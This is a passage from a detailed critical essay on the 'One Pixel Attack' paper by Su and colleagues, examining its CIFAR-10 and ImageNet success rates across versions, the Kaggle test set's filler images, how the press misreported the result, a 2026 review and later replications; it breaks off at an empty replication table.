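In October 2017 and again in February 2018, "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" said that its photographs came from the CIFAR-10 test dataset. Most readers would have taken this to mean the standard set of 10,000 photographs.

In the final version, Su and colleagues say they used the test set of a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. AllConv's attack results are identical in the February 2018 and final versions, so the February photographs must have come from Kaggle too. The October 2017 photographs probably did as well, because the 73.8% is much closer to the later Kaggle results than to those on the original test set.

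Contestants had to submit labels for 300,000 test images, of which only 10,000 counted towards their score. Hugging Face's *CIFAR-10*, a copy of the contest's files with a short description, calls the other 290,000 "junk" meant to discourage cheating. The extra images made labelling the test set by hand thirty times as much work.

The contest's organisers hid the scored test images among filler images, which outnumber them 29 to 1. A random draw of 500 would contain about 17 scored images and 483 filler images, so the headline success rate is based almost entirely on filler.

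Su and colleagues looked through the Kaggle set and found duplicates, as well as images that had been rotated, clipped, blurred or given a few random bad pixels. Kaggle did not release the procedure that produced these images. Su and colleagues argue that this makes the set more practical, because images outside a laboratory often contain unknown noise.

Testing on distorted images is reasonable, since a camera's output can be blurred or badly cropped, and a classifier that works only on clean photographs is of limited use. But an unknown mixture of distortions doesn't represent any particular camera well, and it makes the result hard to compare with attacks on the standard test set. Some of these images also had stray pixels before the attack, so for them the experiment measures the effect of one more bad pixel on a damaged picture, which may be quite different from the effect of one bad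 pixel on a clean picture.

### Photographs that the networks had already mislabelled

Su and colleagues formally state the problem for an image that the classifier labels correctly. But they write that their Kaggle experiment used all images, including wrongly classified ones, "with their true labels predicted by the target CNNs". This phrase needs interpreting because a true label is not the same as a predicted label.

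The authors most likely treated the network's own label for the unaltered photograph as the true one. If they used only the contest's files, they had little choice, because Hugging Face lists a file of labels for the training images but none for the test images. On this reading, the attack succeeded whenever the network's label changed, even if the change corrected a mistake. If the network took a frog for a cat, for example, the authors would have recorded the photograph as a cat and counted a pixel that changed the answer to "frog" as a successful attack.

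This rule can raise the success rate, even though an attack still has to change the network's label to count as a success. A network often has low confidence in its labels for the photographs it gets wrong, so a small change to the image may be enough to change the label.

The experiment could instead have used correct labels from another source and kept the misclassified photographs in the sample. The frog that the network took for a cat would then count as a success before the attack changed a pixel. Each misclassified photograph would add one non-targeted success and at least one of nine possible targeted successes. With AllConv's accuracy of 85.6%, these photographs would account for 14.4 percentage points of the non-targeted rate and 1.6 points of the targeted rate before any attack.

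The wording could also mean that the Kaggle experiment used only photographs the networks had labelled correctly, so that mislabelled ones had no effect on the rate. This reading can hardly be right, because the same sentence contrasts the experiment with one that did use only correctly labelled photographs.

The effect of the mislabelled photographs has an upper limit, which one can work out without knowing which rule the authors followed. Suppose that every one of them counted as a success, whether for free or because one pixel always changed its label. Removing them leaves the lowest rate that the correctly labelled photographs could have had:

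| Network | Reported rate | Lowest possible rate on correctly labelled photographs | Rate on the original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 63.4% | 22.6% |
| NiN | 71.7% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 56.2% | 31.4% |

For AllConv, the calculation is (68.7 − 14.4) / 85.6 = 63.4%. Even in this extreme case, the rate is far above the original test set's rate.

The calculation assumes that the networks were as accurate on the filler as in the published table, which is doubtful. The researchers had no labels for the filler, so they could not have measured accuracy on it. The published accuracies presumably come from the original test set or from the contest's score, which ignores the filler.

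In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new photographs for a test set as similar to the original as they could make it, and found accuracy drops of 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. If the three networks were ten points less accurate on the Kaggle images, the lowest possible rates would be 59%, 63% and 50%, still well above those on the original test set.

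Photographs that the networks mislabelled could explain the whole gap only if accuracy were much lower and every mislabelled image counted as a success. AllConv would have to classify only about 40% of the Kaggle images correctly, NiN about 44% and VGG16 about 53%. Heavy blurring and clipping might lower accuracy that far, but an outsider cannot check this without labels for the 290,000 filler images.

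### The experiment on the original test set

For the second experiment, Su and colleagues used the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set and attacked only photographs that the network had labelled correctly. They ran a true non-targeted attack on 500 photographs per network, which tried to lower the probability of the correct class. On 300 photographs per network they also ran the nine targeted attacks:

| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
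|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted success rate, 500 photographs | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Average confidence | 56.57% | 60.08% | 53.58% |
| Targeted success rate, 300 photographs | 3.41% | 4.78% | 5.63% |
| Non-targeted rate worked out from the targeted runs | 22.67% | 32.00% | 30.33% |
| Average confidence, targeted runs | 54.58% | 55.18% | 51.19% |

These rates correspond to non-targeted successes on 113, 176 and 157 of 500 photographs. The average rate, calculated the same way as the headline figure, is 29.7%, less than half the 67.97% in the abstract. The introduction lists the three rates, but the abstract notes only that the original dataset shows "the same vulnerability".

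The 95% margin of sampling error is ±3.7 percentage points for AllConv, ±4.2 for NiN and ±4.1 for VGG16. AllConv was clearly harder to fool than the other two on these photographs, but the gap between NiN and VGG16 could be chance. On the Kaggle images, VGG16 had been the hardest to fool. These margins account only for the choice of photographs. The experiments used one trained copy of each network, and another copy with different starting weights might give a different rate.

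Success rates fell more for targeted attacks than for non-targeted ones. On AllConv the targeted rate fell by a factor of nearly six, from almost 20% to 3.4%, while the non-targeted rate fell by a factor of three. A vulnerable photograph could now be pushed into an average of about 1.3 wrong classes on AllConv and NiN and 1.7 on VGG16, compared with 2.3 to 2.9 on the Kaggle images.

### Why the rates differ so much

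Su and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the original test images having much less noise. They argue that the networks therefore classify these images more accurately and confidently, which makes them harder to attack. This is plausible, since changing the label requires a much larger shift in probability if a network gives the correct class 99% than if it gives the correct class 45% and another class 40%.

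The paper does not test the explanation, however. It does not report the networks' confidence on unaltered photographs from either set, and its accuracy figures do not help. The researchers retrained the three networks for the second experiment and aimed for about the same accuracy as before. They expected higher accuracy on the original photographs than on Kaggle's, but checking this would require labels for the Kaggle filler.

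At the same time, the authors restricted the attack to photographs the networks already labelled correctly, and altered two of the networks "for better implementation". They removed a pooling layer, which averages neighbouring values, from NiN. They also removed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training, from AllConv's first layer.

AllConv had the largest drop, from 68.7% to 22.6%, so the change to its first layer may have played a part. But that change cannot explain the whole pattern, because the success rate on VGG16 also halved, and "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" mentions no change to VGG16's structure.

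The stopping rule changed as well, which may have lowered the targeted success rates. A run now ended as soon as the target class became more probable than the original class. If a third class was more probable than both at that point, the run did not count as a targeted success, although a longer run might have brought the target class to the top.

The same stopping rule also keeps the confidence low, because when one class has only just overtaken another, neither can be far above 50% unless the successful pixel causes a big jump. "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" cites both the lower success rate and the lower confidence as signs that the networks were more robust on the original photographs. Only the success rate is good evidence for this, because the stopping rule would have lowered the confidence anyway.

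They also write that VGG16 "becomes much more vulnerable" on the original test set. The attack's success rate against it fell from 63.5% to 31.4%, so this can be true only relative to AllConv, for which the rate fell further.

Differences between the photographs remain the most likely main cause of the gap. The mislabelled photographs could explain the whole gap only if the networks got about half of the Kaggle images wrong, which would itself mean that those images were very unlike the standard test set. Attacking the same trained networks on both sets, with one stopping rule, would have separated the effect of the photographs from everything else. The Kaggle results for the few scored images could also have been reported separately, although 17 photographs per network would have been too few to settle much.

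### "Most of the natural images"

In February 2018, Su and colleagues set the one-pixel attack beside two earlier attacks in a table and wrote in its caption that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images". The final version of the table has new one-pixel results, but the caption is the same:

| Attack | Pixels changed | Success on NiN | Success on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack, February 2018 version | 1 | 72.85% | 63.53% |
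| One-pixel attack, final version | 1 | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search | 33 (NiN), 30 (VGG16) | 97.89% | 97.98% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues' gradient attack | 1,024 | 93.67% | 90.93% |

The February figures supported the caption, at least for the Kaggle images, but the new ones contradict it. On the original test set, the attack failed on about two thirds of the photographs for both networks in the table, and on more than three quarters for AllConv. Sampling error cannot explain the discrepancy, because the upper ends of the 95% intervals for the success rates are 26%, 39% and 36%.

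The main text still describes the attack as competitive with earlier methods that distort the image much more. That description was already generous in February 2018, when the local search succeeded on 98% of images by changing about thirty pixels. In the final figures, the earlier attacks succeed nearly three times as often as the one-pixel attack. The one-pixel attack's advantage is how little of the image it needs to change, and a success rate of around a third is remarkable enough for one pixel in 1,024.

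Success rates from differential evolution are lower limits, so "most" could still be true of the original test set if the search missed many pixels that work. To pass one half, a better search would have to succeed on 138 of the 387 photographs on which the original search failed for AllConv, 94 of 343 for VGG16 and 75 of 324 for NiN. That many misses seem unlikely, because the nine targeted runs each searched every photograph from a different starting population, and together they still left at least 68% of the photographs with their original label.

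## The ImageNet experiment on AlexNet

In February 2018 Su and colleagues reported that changing one pixel could also change the label of 41.22% of ImageNet photographs, which have about fifty times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. In the final version of the paper the rate is 16.04%, based on only 150 photographs. Both rates come from attacks on one network, AlexNet.

### One network and 150 photographs

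AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Su and colleagues attacked the copy released by the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center (BVLC) and reported its accuracy on unaltered photographs as 57.26%.

The final version of the paper used 150 photographs drawn at random from the ImageNet test set. The originals are JPEG files, which lose some detail each time they are saved. The researchers converted them to PNG, which loses none, and resized each one to 227 by 227 pixels to fit AlexNet's input. They then ran a single non-targeted attack on each photograph, changing one pixel of the resized picture. They did not try three or five pixels because they mainly wanted to know whether a one-pixel change could work on larger images and whether the computation was feasible.

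To save time, "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" kept the query budget from CIFAR-10, at most about 40,400 queries per run. A resized ImageNet photograph has 51,529 pixel positions, so a run could not try every position even once. With every colour included, there are about 860 billion possible one-pixel changes, and a run could test at most about one in 21 million of them, compared with one in 430,000 on CIFAR-10. Differential evolution is therefore more likely to have missed a suitable pixel on ImageNet, which makes its success rate there a weaker lower limit on the share of images vulnerable to a one-pixel change.

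### From 41.22% to 16.04%

The two versions differ in more than the success rate:

| | February 2018 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 600 from the validation set | 150 from the test set |
| Preparation described | Resized to 227 by 227 | Converted to PNG, then resized to 227 by 227 with a nearest-pixel filter |
| AlexNet's accuracy | 57.26% | 57.26% |
| Success rate | 41.22% | 16.04% |
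| Average confidence | 5.5% | 22.91% |
| Average colour change per channel | 101 steps | 158 steps |
| Average queries | 25,600 | 25,600 |

In an intermediate version, Su and colleagues still report 41.22% of validation images in the abstract and introduction, but 16.04% of test images in the results section. Someone who read only the abstract would have seen the outdated rate.

The paper does not explain the drop. Chance cannot account for it, since the gap is 25 percentage points and the standard error of the difference is under four. The described search settings did not change. The remaining possible causes are the photographs, how the researchers prepared them, and how they counted successes, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell which is responsible.

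### How precise the rate is

The 16.04% success rate on AlexNet does not match any whole number of the 150 photographs. Changing the label on 24 of them gives 16%, and changing it on 25 gives 16.67%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The earlier result has the same problem, because 247 out of 600 is 41.17% and 248 is 41.33%.

If 24 attacks succeeded, which is the most likely count, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 11% to 23%. The average confidence of 22.91% is based on only about two dozen photographs.

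### The true class of an unlabelled photograph

ImageNet's organisers published labels for the validation photographs but not for the test photographs. The attack lowers the probability of a photograph's true class, so it requires that label, and Su and colleagues do not say how they obtained it. After describing the resizing, they write only that they followed the same procedure as on CIFAR-10.

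On the Kaggle photographs, the authors most likely treated the network's own label as the true one. If they did the same here, the 16.04% figure includes every photograph on which AlexNet changed its answer, including any it had misclassified before the attack.

The distinction between correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs matters more on ImageNet because AlexNet makes many more mistakes. At its stated accuracy, it would have mislabelled about 64 of the 150 photographs and correctly labelled about 86 before the attack. The published result is compatible with any success rate on the correctly labelled photographs from 0%, if all 24 successes were among the 64, to 28% (24 of 86), if none were.

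The 16.04% can't be the share of all photographs that ended with a label different from the real one, because AlexNet's mistakes before the attack would alone have produced a rate of about 43%.

Counting images that AlexNet already misclassified as successes could, however, produce the February 2018 figure. The validation labels are public, and 41.22% is within sampling error of AlexNet's error rate of 42.74%. If these images were counted, the changed pixels contributed almost nothing. But the match is probably a coincidence, for two reasons. AlexNet's ordinary mistakes are unlikely to have an average probability as low as 5.5%. Many of the misclassified images would also have met the stopping rule at once, whereas the successful runs took an average of 25,600 queries.

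The paper could have settled the matter by reporting how many of the attacked photographs AlexNet labelled correctly beforehand. The 57.26% is not that figure, because it is the same in both versions of the paper although the photographs changed, and it does not correspond to a whole number of photographs out of either 600 or 150.

### Low confidence and similar classes

In the final version, Su and colleagues still discuss a confidence of 5.53%, a figure left over from the earlier experiment, although their table now gives 22.91%. They argue that if the winning class has only 5.53%, each of the other 999 must have even less, so the attack has reduced AlexNet's output to a "nearly uniform" distribution.

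Even the old figure of 5.53% does not support this. A uniform distribution over a thousand classes would give each 0.1%, and 5.53% is 55 times that. Eighteen classes at about 5.5% each would use up nearly all the probability, leaving almost none for the other 982. A network with that output has narrowed the picture down to a few candidates without clearly favoring one. The new figure of 22.91% fits the paper's description even less well.

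Low confidence makes the successes less impressive, especially since many ImageNet classes are hard to tell apart. Suppose AlexNet gives one breed of terrier 24% and a similar breed 22%. A small change in these confidences can reverse their order, and the attack then counts as a success, just as it would if the label changed from terrier to truck. The paper reports how often each class changed into each other class for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, so most of the ImageNet successes could be confusions that a person might also make.

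The ImageNet contest allowed for such confusions, since its main score counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five most probable ones. A photograph whose true class slips from first place to second is still correctly labelled by that standard. It would have been useful to also report how often the attack pushed the true class out of the top five, and that rate would probably have been lower.

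### What resizing does to the picture

The nearest-pixel filter builds the small picture by copying the closest pixel of the original for each position and dropping the rest. It keeps only 27% of the 187,500 pixels in a 500 by 375 photograph. Because it does no averaging, diagonal edges come out jagged and thin lines can break up. Making every photograph square also distorts the shapes of the objects in it.

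AlexNet may well be less certain about such pictures, which would put them closer to a decision boundary before the attack begins. Su and colleagues acknowledge that another method, such as cropping the centre of the photograph, could change both AlexNet's accuracy and the attack's success rate, but they tested only one and left the comparison for future work.

The filter also affects what an attacker could do with the original file. In the example above, a change to a pixel that the filter keeps would carry over in full, while a change to any of the other 73% would have no effect. A resizing program that averages blocks of four pixels would reduce a change to any one pixel to a quarter of its size, so the average successful change of 158 steps per channel would shrink to about 40. The experiment therefore applies most directly to an attacker who can alter the picture after resizing.

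### "Generalizes well to large size images"

Su and colleagues concluded in February 2018 that the attack "generalizes well to large size images", and they kept the sentence after the success rate fell from 41% to 16%. The final rate is less than a quarter of the rate on the Kaggle photographs, and lower than the 23% to 35% on the original CIFAR-10 test set. They observe elsewhere in the paper that AlexNet was harder to fool, because the probability of the true class fell less during the search.

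The experiment shows that changing one pixel in 51,529 can be enough to change the label of some photographs, which is surprising in itself. Showing that the attack generalises well would have required testing more than one network, preferably including a better one. AlexNet was seven years old when the final version of the paper came out, and it mislabels more than two photographs in five. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, mislabels about one in four. A more accurate network may be as easy to fool with one pixel, but an experiment on AlexNet cannot show that.

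A query budget scaled to the number of pixel positions would have been about two million per photograph. A search of that length might have found pixels that the shorter one missed, though these results don't show how many, so the experiment may understate the attack's success rate.

Later writers have concluded the opposite, that larger images protect a network. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), a paper about planting hidden triggers in training data, compares the attack's 67.9% success rate on 32 by 32 images with 16.04% on "224x224 ImageNet" but doesn't name AlexNet. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, attribute the lower rate to the larger input and richer features.

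Image size is a plausible cause of the lower success rate on ImageNet, since one pixel makes up a much smaller share of a larger picture. But the two experiments also differ in the network, the photographs, the number of classes and the quantity the search optimised. Some of these differences, such as ImageNet's many similar classes and AlexNet's low accuracy, should make ImageNet easier to attack. A fair test would train one type of network on the same photographs at several sizes and give each attack a budget proportional to the number of pixels.

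### Later attacks on full-size photographs

In *Pixle*, Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022) ran a larger experiment on newer networks, using a five-pixel version of the differential-evolution attack as a baseline for their own method. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. The network had labelled all of them correctly before the attack, which avoids the main ambiguity in the AlexNet result.

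| Attack on ImageNet | Network | Pixels changed | Photographs | Most queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, February 2018 | AlexNet | 1 | 600 | 40,400 | 41.22% |
| Su and colleagues, final version | AlexNet | 1 | 150 | 40,400 | 16.04% |
| Ponponi and colleagues | ResNet50 | 5 | 1,000 | 5,100 | 47.7% |
| Ponponi and colleagues | VGG16 | 5 | 1,000 | 5,100 | 31.9% |

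Ponponi and colleagues write that the one-pixel attack works well on small images but "fails" on larger ones. Their own five-pixel baseline hardly supports this, since it changed the label of nearly half the photographs on ResNet50 with about an eighth of the queries that Su and colleagues had allowed. It looks like a failure only in comparison with their new method, which succeeded on 98% of the photographs but changed an average of 156 pixels.

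Their results also show that larger pictures were not always harder to attack. On TinyImageNet, a set of smaller pictures with fewer classes, the same five-pixel attack succeeded on only 21.0% of images for ResNet50, less than half its rate on full-size photographs. For VGG16 the table gives 31.9% on both sets, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The networks for the two sets were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

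These figures can't be converted into one-pixel rates. The AlexNet attack in Su and colleagues' companion paper also changed five pixels, so it doesn't provide a one-pixel rate either. *Pixle* includes one single-pixel success on ImageNet, in which copying a pixel to another place in a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, changed the label to "vase". When the method copied pixels one at a time, it succeeded on 94.5% of photographs for ResNet50 and 95.6% for VGG16, but it changed an average of 29 and 24 pixels, respectively. The spread around both averages was about as large as the averages, so some photographs needed far fewer changes. *Pixle* does not report how many needed only one.

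Recent work has added little on success rates. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published up to February 2026 and found that nearly all the evidence concerns conventional convolutional networks. They found virtually no standardised tests on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate each patch to all the others. For differential evolution, they give a combined success range of 42% to 71% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the range does not show the rate on ImageNet alone.

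The review also covers a March 2026 one-pixel attack by Nam and colleagues on high-resolution images, which targets ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. Morshed and colleagues report that it needs about 50.3% fewer queries, but give no success rate. For a program-guided search, which also saves queries, they describe the success rate only as "high". Saving queries helps an attacker, but an attack that uses half as many can still fail on most photographs. The closest figure to a recent success rate in the review is from medicine, where a one-pixel attack reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 88% to 69%.

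Researchers who test networks on full-size photographs now usually let attacks change many more pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a test on XCiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, that allows 50 changed pixels, about the same share of the picture as one pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph. An existing gradient-based attack still failed on 30.5% of the images.

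## How the press and later surveys reported the result

The first reporters to cover the one-pixel attack worked from the 24 October 2017 version of the paper. That version had no ImageNet experiment and tested only one network, AllConv, which labelled 86.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Most reporters gave the success rate accurately but made the experiment sound broader than it was.

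### The first reports

On 27 October the programmer Michael Tsai posted the abstract of Su and colleagues' paper on a blog, including the attack's success rate of 73.8% and average confidence of 98.7%. The news stories that followed generally reported the success rate but not the confidence.

The Lifeboat Foundation's short item *How Do You Turn a Dog into a Car?*, apparently first published by MIT Technology Review, reports success rates of about 74% for one pixel and 87% for five. It also mentions that the images had only 1,024 pixels. The figures match the paper, but the dog photograph used as an example in the paper was a rare case, because changing one pixel could move it to any of the nine wrong classes.

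The Register, a British technology news site, also covered the paper. In a summary of that report, DV Hardware called the small size of the images a big caveat and calculated that a photograph of 280,000 pixels would require 273 altered pixels, the same share as one pixel in 1,024. This was an extrapolation, because nobody had yet run the attack on larger photographs. When Su and colleagues did so, a single pixel was sometimes enough. DV Hardware also wrote that the attack had worked on training images, but the researchers had used test images, which the network had not seen during training.

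### The BBC's "state-of-the-art" systems

BBC News had published *AI image recognition fooled by single pixel change* by 7 November 2017, when ArnoldIT's *Great Moments in Image Recognition* (2017) quoted it. The BBC correctly reported that changing one pixel produced wrong labels for about 74% of the test images. But it also wrote that the attacks caught out "all the state-of-the-art image recognition systems they tested".

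At that point the paper covered only one network, AllConv, a design from 2014. The researchers' copy mislabelled about 13% of CIFAR-10 photographs, while the best published networks mislabelled fewer than 4%. Su may already have had results for other networks, since the version of 16 November added NiN and VGG16, but those weren't state of the art in 2017 either.

The BBC did not mention how small the pictures were, which probably misled readers more than the description of the networks. A reader who imagines an ordinary photograph will think the change was far smaller than it was. Changing one pixel in 1,024 is equivalent to changing almost 12,000 pixels in a 12-megapixel phone photograph. ArnoldIT's writer went straight from the BBC's summary to asking about facial recognition.

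The BBC described a taxi and a stealth bomber that the network took for dogs. CIFAR-10 has no class for either, so the correct labels would have been "automobile" and "airplane", two of its ten classes. The BBC contrasted these errors with near misses, such as a cat labelled as a dog, but did not mention that the paper had singled out the change from cat to dog as an easy one.

Sydney Business Insights, a University of Sydney site, retold the BBC story and added a larger error. It reported that the AI had misidentified the object "in every instance tested", although the attack had failed on about a quarter of the photographs. The writer may have misread the BBC's claim about all the systems as a claim about all the images.

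### What Su and Athalye told the BBC

Su told the BBC that, as far as the researchers knew, no dataset or network was much more robust than the others. The November version of the paper partly supported this for networks, with success rates of 66% to 74% on three of them. The researchers' later results contradicted the claim about datasets, as the attack succeeded less than half as often on the original CIFAR-10 test set as on the Kaggle images.

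Su also suggested that some images lie close to a boundary, so a small change can push them across it and give them a different label. The BBC presented this explanation as speculation and described the boundaries as lying between the many decisions that a network makes as it analyses a picture. In the paper, however, a decision boundary separates images with different final labels.

The BBC's other expert was Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had not worked on the one-pixel attack. Athalye said that defending neural networks was an open problem and that researchers had broken almost all of the many defences proposed so far. Adding adversarial examples to the training data was one promising approach, but Athalye did not think it solved everything. Athalye also said that no malicious attacks of this kind had happened in real life.

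Athalye added that adversarial examples were not "some weird 'corner case'", because MIT researchers had made a single object that fooled a network from many viewpoints. The object was evidence about adversarial examples in general, but not about the one-pixel attack, which Su and colleagues had tested only on digital images.

### The turtle and the rifle

Athalye, Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Kevin Kwok made a 3D-printed turtle that Google's Inception network labelled as a rifle. MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects* explains that their method had to allow for lighting and camera noise. The method was almost the opposite of the one-pixel attack. According to Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, the MIT group's algorithm slightly alters the colour or brightness of every pixel in an image.

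Gizmodo reported the one-pixel attack and MIT's 3D-printed turtle as one result. Gizmodo Australia carried the uncorrected article, which said that Japanese researchers had tricked an AI into classifying the turtle as a rifle "by changing a single pixel". The article calls Athalye a co-author of "the MIT paper" without having mentioned one, so the writer had probably read about both papers and taken them for the same work.

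The mix-up made the one-pixel attack look much more dangerous. A printed turtle can fool a camera that films it from different angles, whereas Su and colleagues had to alter a pixel in the image file. Gizmodo then asked what would happen if a security robot mistook a harmless object for a gun, or if someone disguised a gun as a turtle. The MIT team was more cautious even about its own method, pointing out that 3D printing is slow and expensive and that airport security uses X-rays, which would make it extremely difficult to disguise a bomb this way.

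Gizmodo's *MIT Researchers Trick AI Into Thinking 3D-Printed Turtle Is a Rifle* carries a notice admitting that an earlier version misattributed the research. The corrected article still incorrectly presents the ability to choose the wrong label as something that set the MIT work apart. Su and colleagues had already chosen a target label in every run, and had reached it in 23% of them.

Despite the correction, Gizmodo repeated the error in a 2018 article about images that fool both people and machines. It wrote that a single misplaced pixel had made an AI mistake a turtle for a rifle in a Japanese experiment.

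PC Perspective's *sir place the turtle on the ground and back away slowly* (2017) distinguished the two research groups but misdescribed the MIT method. The MIT researchers had altered the turtle's surface so that it would keep fooling the network as the angle and lighting changed, but the writer thought that the different angles and lighting had created the noise that fooled it.

The BBC's story may have encouraged the confusion by putting a headline about a single pixel above a picture of the turtle, although its text credits each group correctly. LabSix, the student group behind the turtle, lists the story among the press coverage of its own paper.

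### Hackaday's objection

In April 2018 Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, covered the attack after a reader sent in a YouTube video about it. Its writer was one of the few to object that the result was less impressive than it sounded. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so each pixel mattered, especially once a convolutional filter had combined it with its neighbours.

The article then made the opposite mistake from the BBC's, describing the networks as worse than they were. It gave them a "classification success rate" of around 68%, but that was the attack's success rate, 68.36% in the version of the paper available at the time. The three networks correctly labelled between 85% and 88% of unaltered photographs.

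Hackaday based its argument on the wrong accuracy figure, 68%. The writer reasoned that a network with such low accuracy must be unsure about many pictures, so it should be easy to tip it from its first choice to its second. The networks' real accuracy does not support this reasoning, though a network's confidence probably does affect how easily one pixel can change its label.

Hackaday also overlooked the ImageNet experiment, which had been in the abstract since February. The experiment's reported success rate of 41% on images fifty times as large was evidence that small image size did not explain the whole effect. The reported rate later fell to 16%, which made the objection about size stronger than it had been on the evidence available in April 2018.

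Some readers' comments were more perceptive than the press coverage. One reader thought that a picture labelled as both cat and dog did look like both, which fits the paper's finding that cats and dogs were especially easy to confuse. Another proposed retraining the network on the altered pictures, and someone replied that the network might learn only to smooth out a single odd pixel and fail again when the error changed slightly. A third suggested blurring, rotating or rescaling the picture and trusting the label only if it stayed the same.

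### Outdated figures in the literature

The paper by Su and colleagues went through several versions, and its abstract reported a success rate of 70.97% and an average confidence of 97.47% only from 16 November 2017 to 16 February 2018. Two early surveys of adversarial examples, one of them by Yuan and colleagues, nevertheless repeat both numbers. DeepAI, a website that collects research papers, also displays the November abstract.

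The old success rate is only slightly misleading, because it is just three percentage points above the final 67.97%. The old confidence figure of 97.47% is much more misleading, because a reader who finds it in a survey will conclude that the networks were almost certain of their wrong answers, when the final average was 74.03%.

Authors who rely on the abstract of any version of the paper will also miss the much lower success rates on the original CIFAR-10 test set, but a 2023 review reports them.

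As of 7 April 2026, the academic search engine Scinapse listed 1,806 citations of the journal article by Su and colleagues.

### The 2026 systematic review

In October 2026 Morshed and colleagues published a systematic review of one-pixel attacks and defences. They followed PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting how a review found and selected its studies. They searched Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science for "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack", combined with terms such as "deep learning", and found 3,929 records. They removed 3,647 as duplicates and 209 as irrelevant, which left 73 papers. They could not obtain 25 of those and rejected 16 more, so 32 remained.

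The number of duplicates is hard to believe. Google Scholar supplied 3,113 of the records, and the other two databases together supplied 816. If each database listed each paper once, overlap between them could account for at most 816 duplicates. The other 2,831 would have to be repeats within a single database or papers that the reviewers dropped for some other reason. The reviewers also could not obtain 25 papers, a third of those that had passed the first screening.

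Morshed and colleagues scored the 32 studies for reproducibility, variety of data and rigour. They rated 28 as reproducible but found full code for only two. Most studies relied on a narrow range of images, mainly MNIST, CIFAR-10 and simple synthetic pictures, and only four earned a high score for variety. The reviewers warn that this could exaggerate the danger to real systems, because a single pixel matters more in a small, simple picture. They also found little relation between a study's citation count and its scores.

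Morshed and colleagues also found the reporting uneven. Success rate was the most common measure, while their summary lists seven studies that reported changes in confidence and three that reported running time or queries. The count of three is probably too low, because they name four others elsewhere in the review. They caution against ranking attack methods by published success rates, because the studies used different networks, data and goals.

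Their own summary of those rates is inconsistent. They give several figures for the success of one-pixel attacks, most of them explicitly for differential evolution:

| Part of the review | Images | Success rate | Subject of the cited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the attack | CIFAR-10 | up to 68% | Attacks on pathology images |
| History of the attack | ImageNet | around 16% | Attacks on pathology images |
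| History of the attack | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | up to 42% | A defence against attacks on several pixels |
| Comparison of methods | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 42–71% | Adversarial examples in general |
| Closing discussion | Not stated | around 72% | Maps of a network's internal activity |

The first two rates match those in the final abstract by Su and colleagues, but Morshed and colleagues credit them to a different paper. The range of 42% to 71% can't be right for both datasets if the ImageNet rate is 16%. Even 42% is higher than any rate Su and colleagues obtained on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

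The review does cite the journal article by Su and colleagues in another table, for a success rate of 58.68% on LeNet, an early convolutional network, but they did not test LeNet in that article. The review has probably attached some reference numbers to the wrong papers, so anyone using a figure from it should check the original study.

The abstract goes furthest beyond the evidence. It states that changing a single pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification" in fields including medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and quantum communication. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, most of the attacks failed, and the successful ones had an average confidence of only 54% to 60%. The review's own figures for other fields are also mixed. A physical version of the attack on traffic signs succeeded 25% of the time. Attacks on networks that detect intrusions in quantum communication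 succeeded 52.8% of the time overall, but targeted attacks succeeded only 6% to 17% of the time.

Morshed and colleagues also rate ordinary high-resolution photographs as less vulnerable, partly because, they say, vision transformers and some newer convolutional networks spread their attention across the picture. But they write elsewhere that none of the 32 studies measured whether the design of vision transformers protects them from one-pixel changes, so the rating is a guess for transformers.

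Morshed and colleagues end the review by proposing regulations that would require robustness tests for high-risk systems and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, and would make companies liable for deploying inadequately tested models. They soften the liability demand because blur, sensor noise and compression weaken many single-pixel changes before the image reaches a classifier. A company whose system reads image files directly would have to test it against digital attacks, while a company that uses cameras would also have to test against attacks that someone could carry out in front of the lens.

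## Replications with other code and other networks

Researchers who repeated the one-pixel attack on the original CIFAR-10 test set usually changed the network's label for between a tenth and a third of the photographs. These results are consistent with the lower rates that Su and colleagues reported for that set and are far below the 68% in the paper's abstract.

### Kondratyuk's seven networks

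In 2018 Dan Kondratyuk rewrote the attack for Keras, a software library for neural networks, and published the code on GitHub as *Hyperparticle/one-pixel-attack-keras*. Kondratyuk tested the attack on seven networks, using 100 CIFAR-10 images for each. Each search used 400 candidates and up to 75 generations, or at most 30,400 queries.

LeNet is a small early network with 62,000 weights, and the pure convolutional network resembles AllConv. ResNet and Wide ResNet have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers. DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later layers. CapsNet groups its units into capsules and sends each capsule's output mainly to the later capsules whose outputs are consistent with it.

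| Network | Accuracy | One pixel | 95% interval | Three pixels | Five pixels | Targeted, one pixel | Targeted, three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
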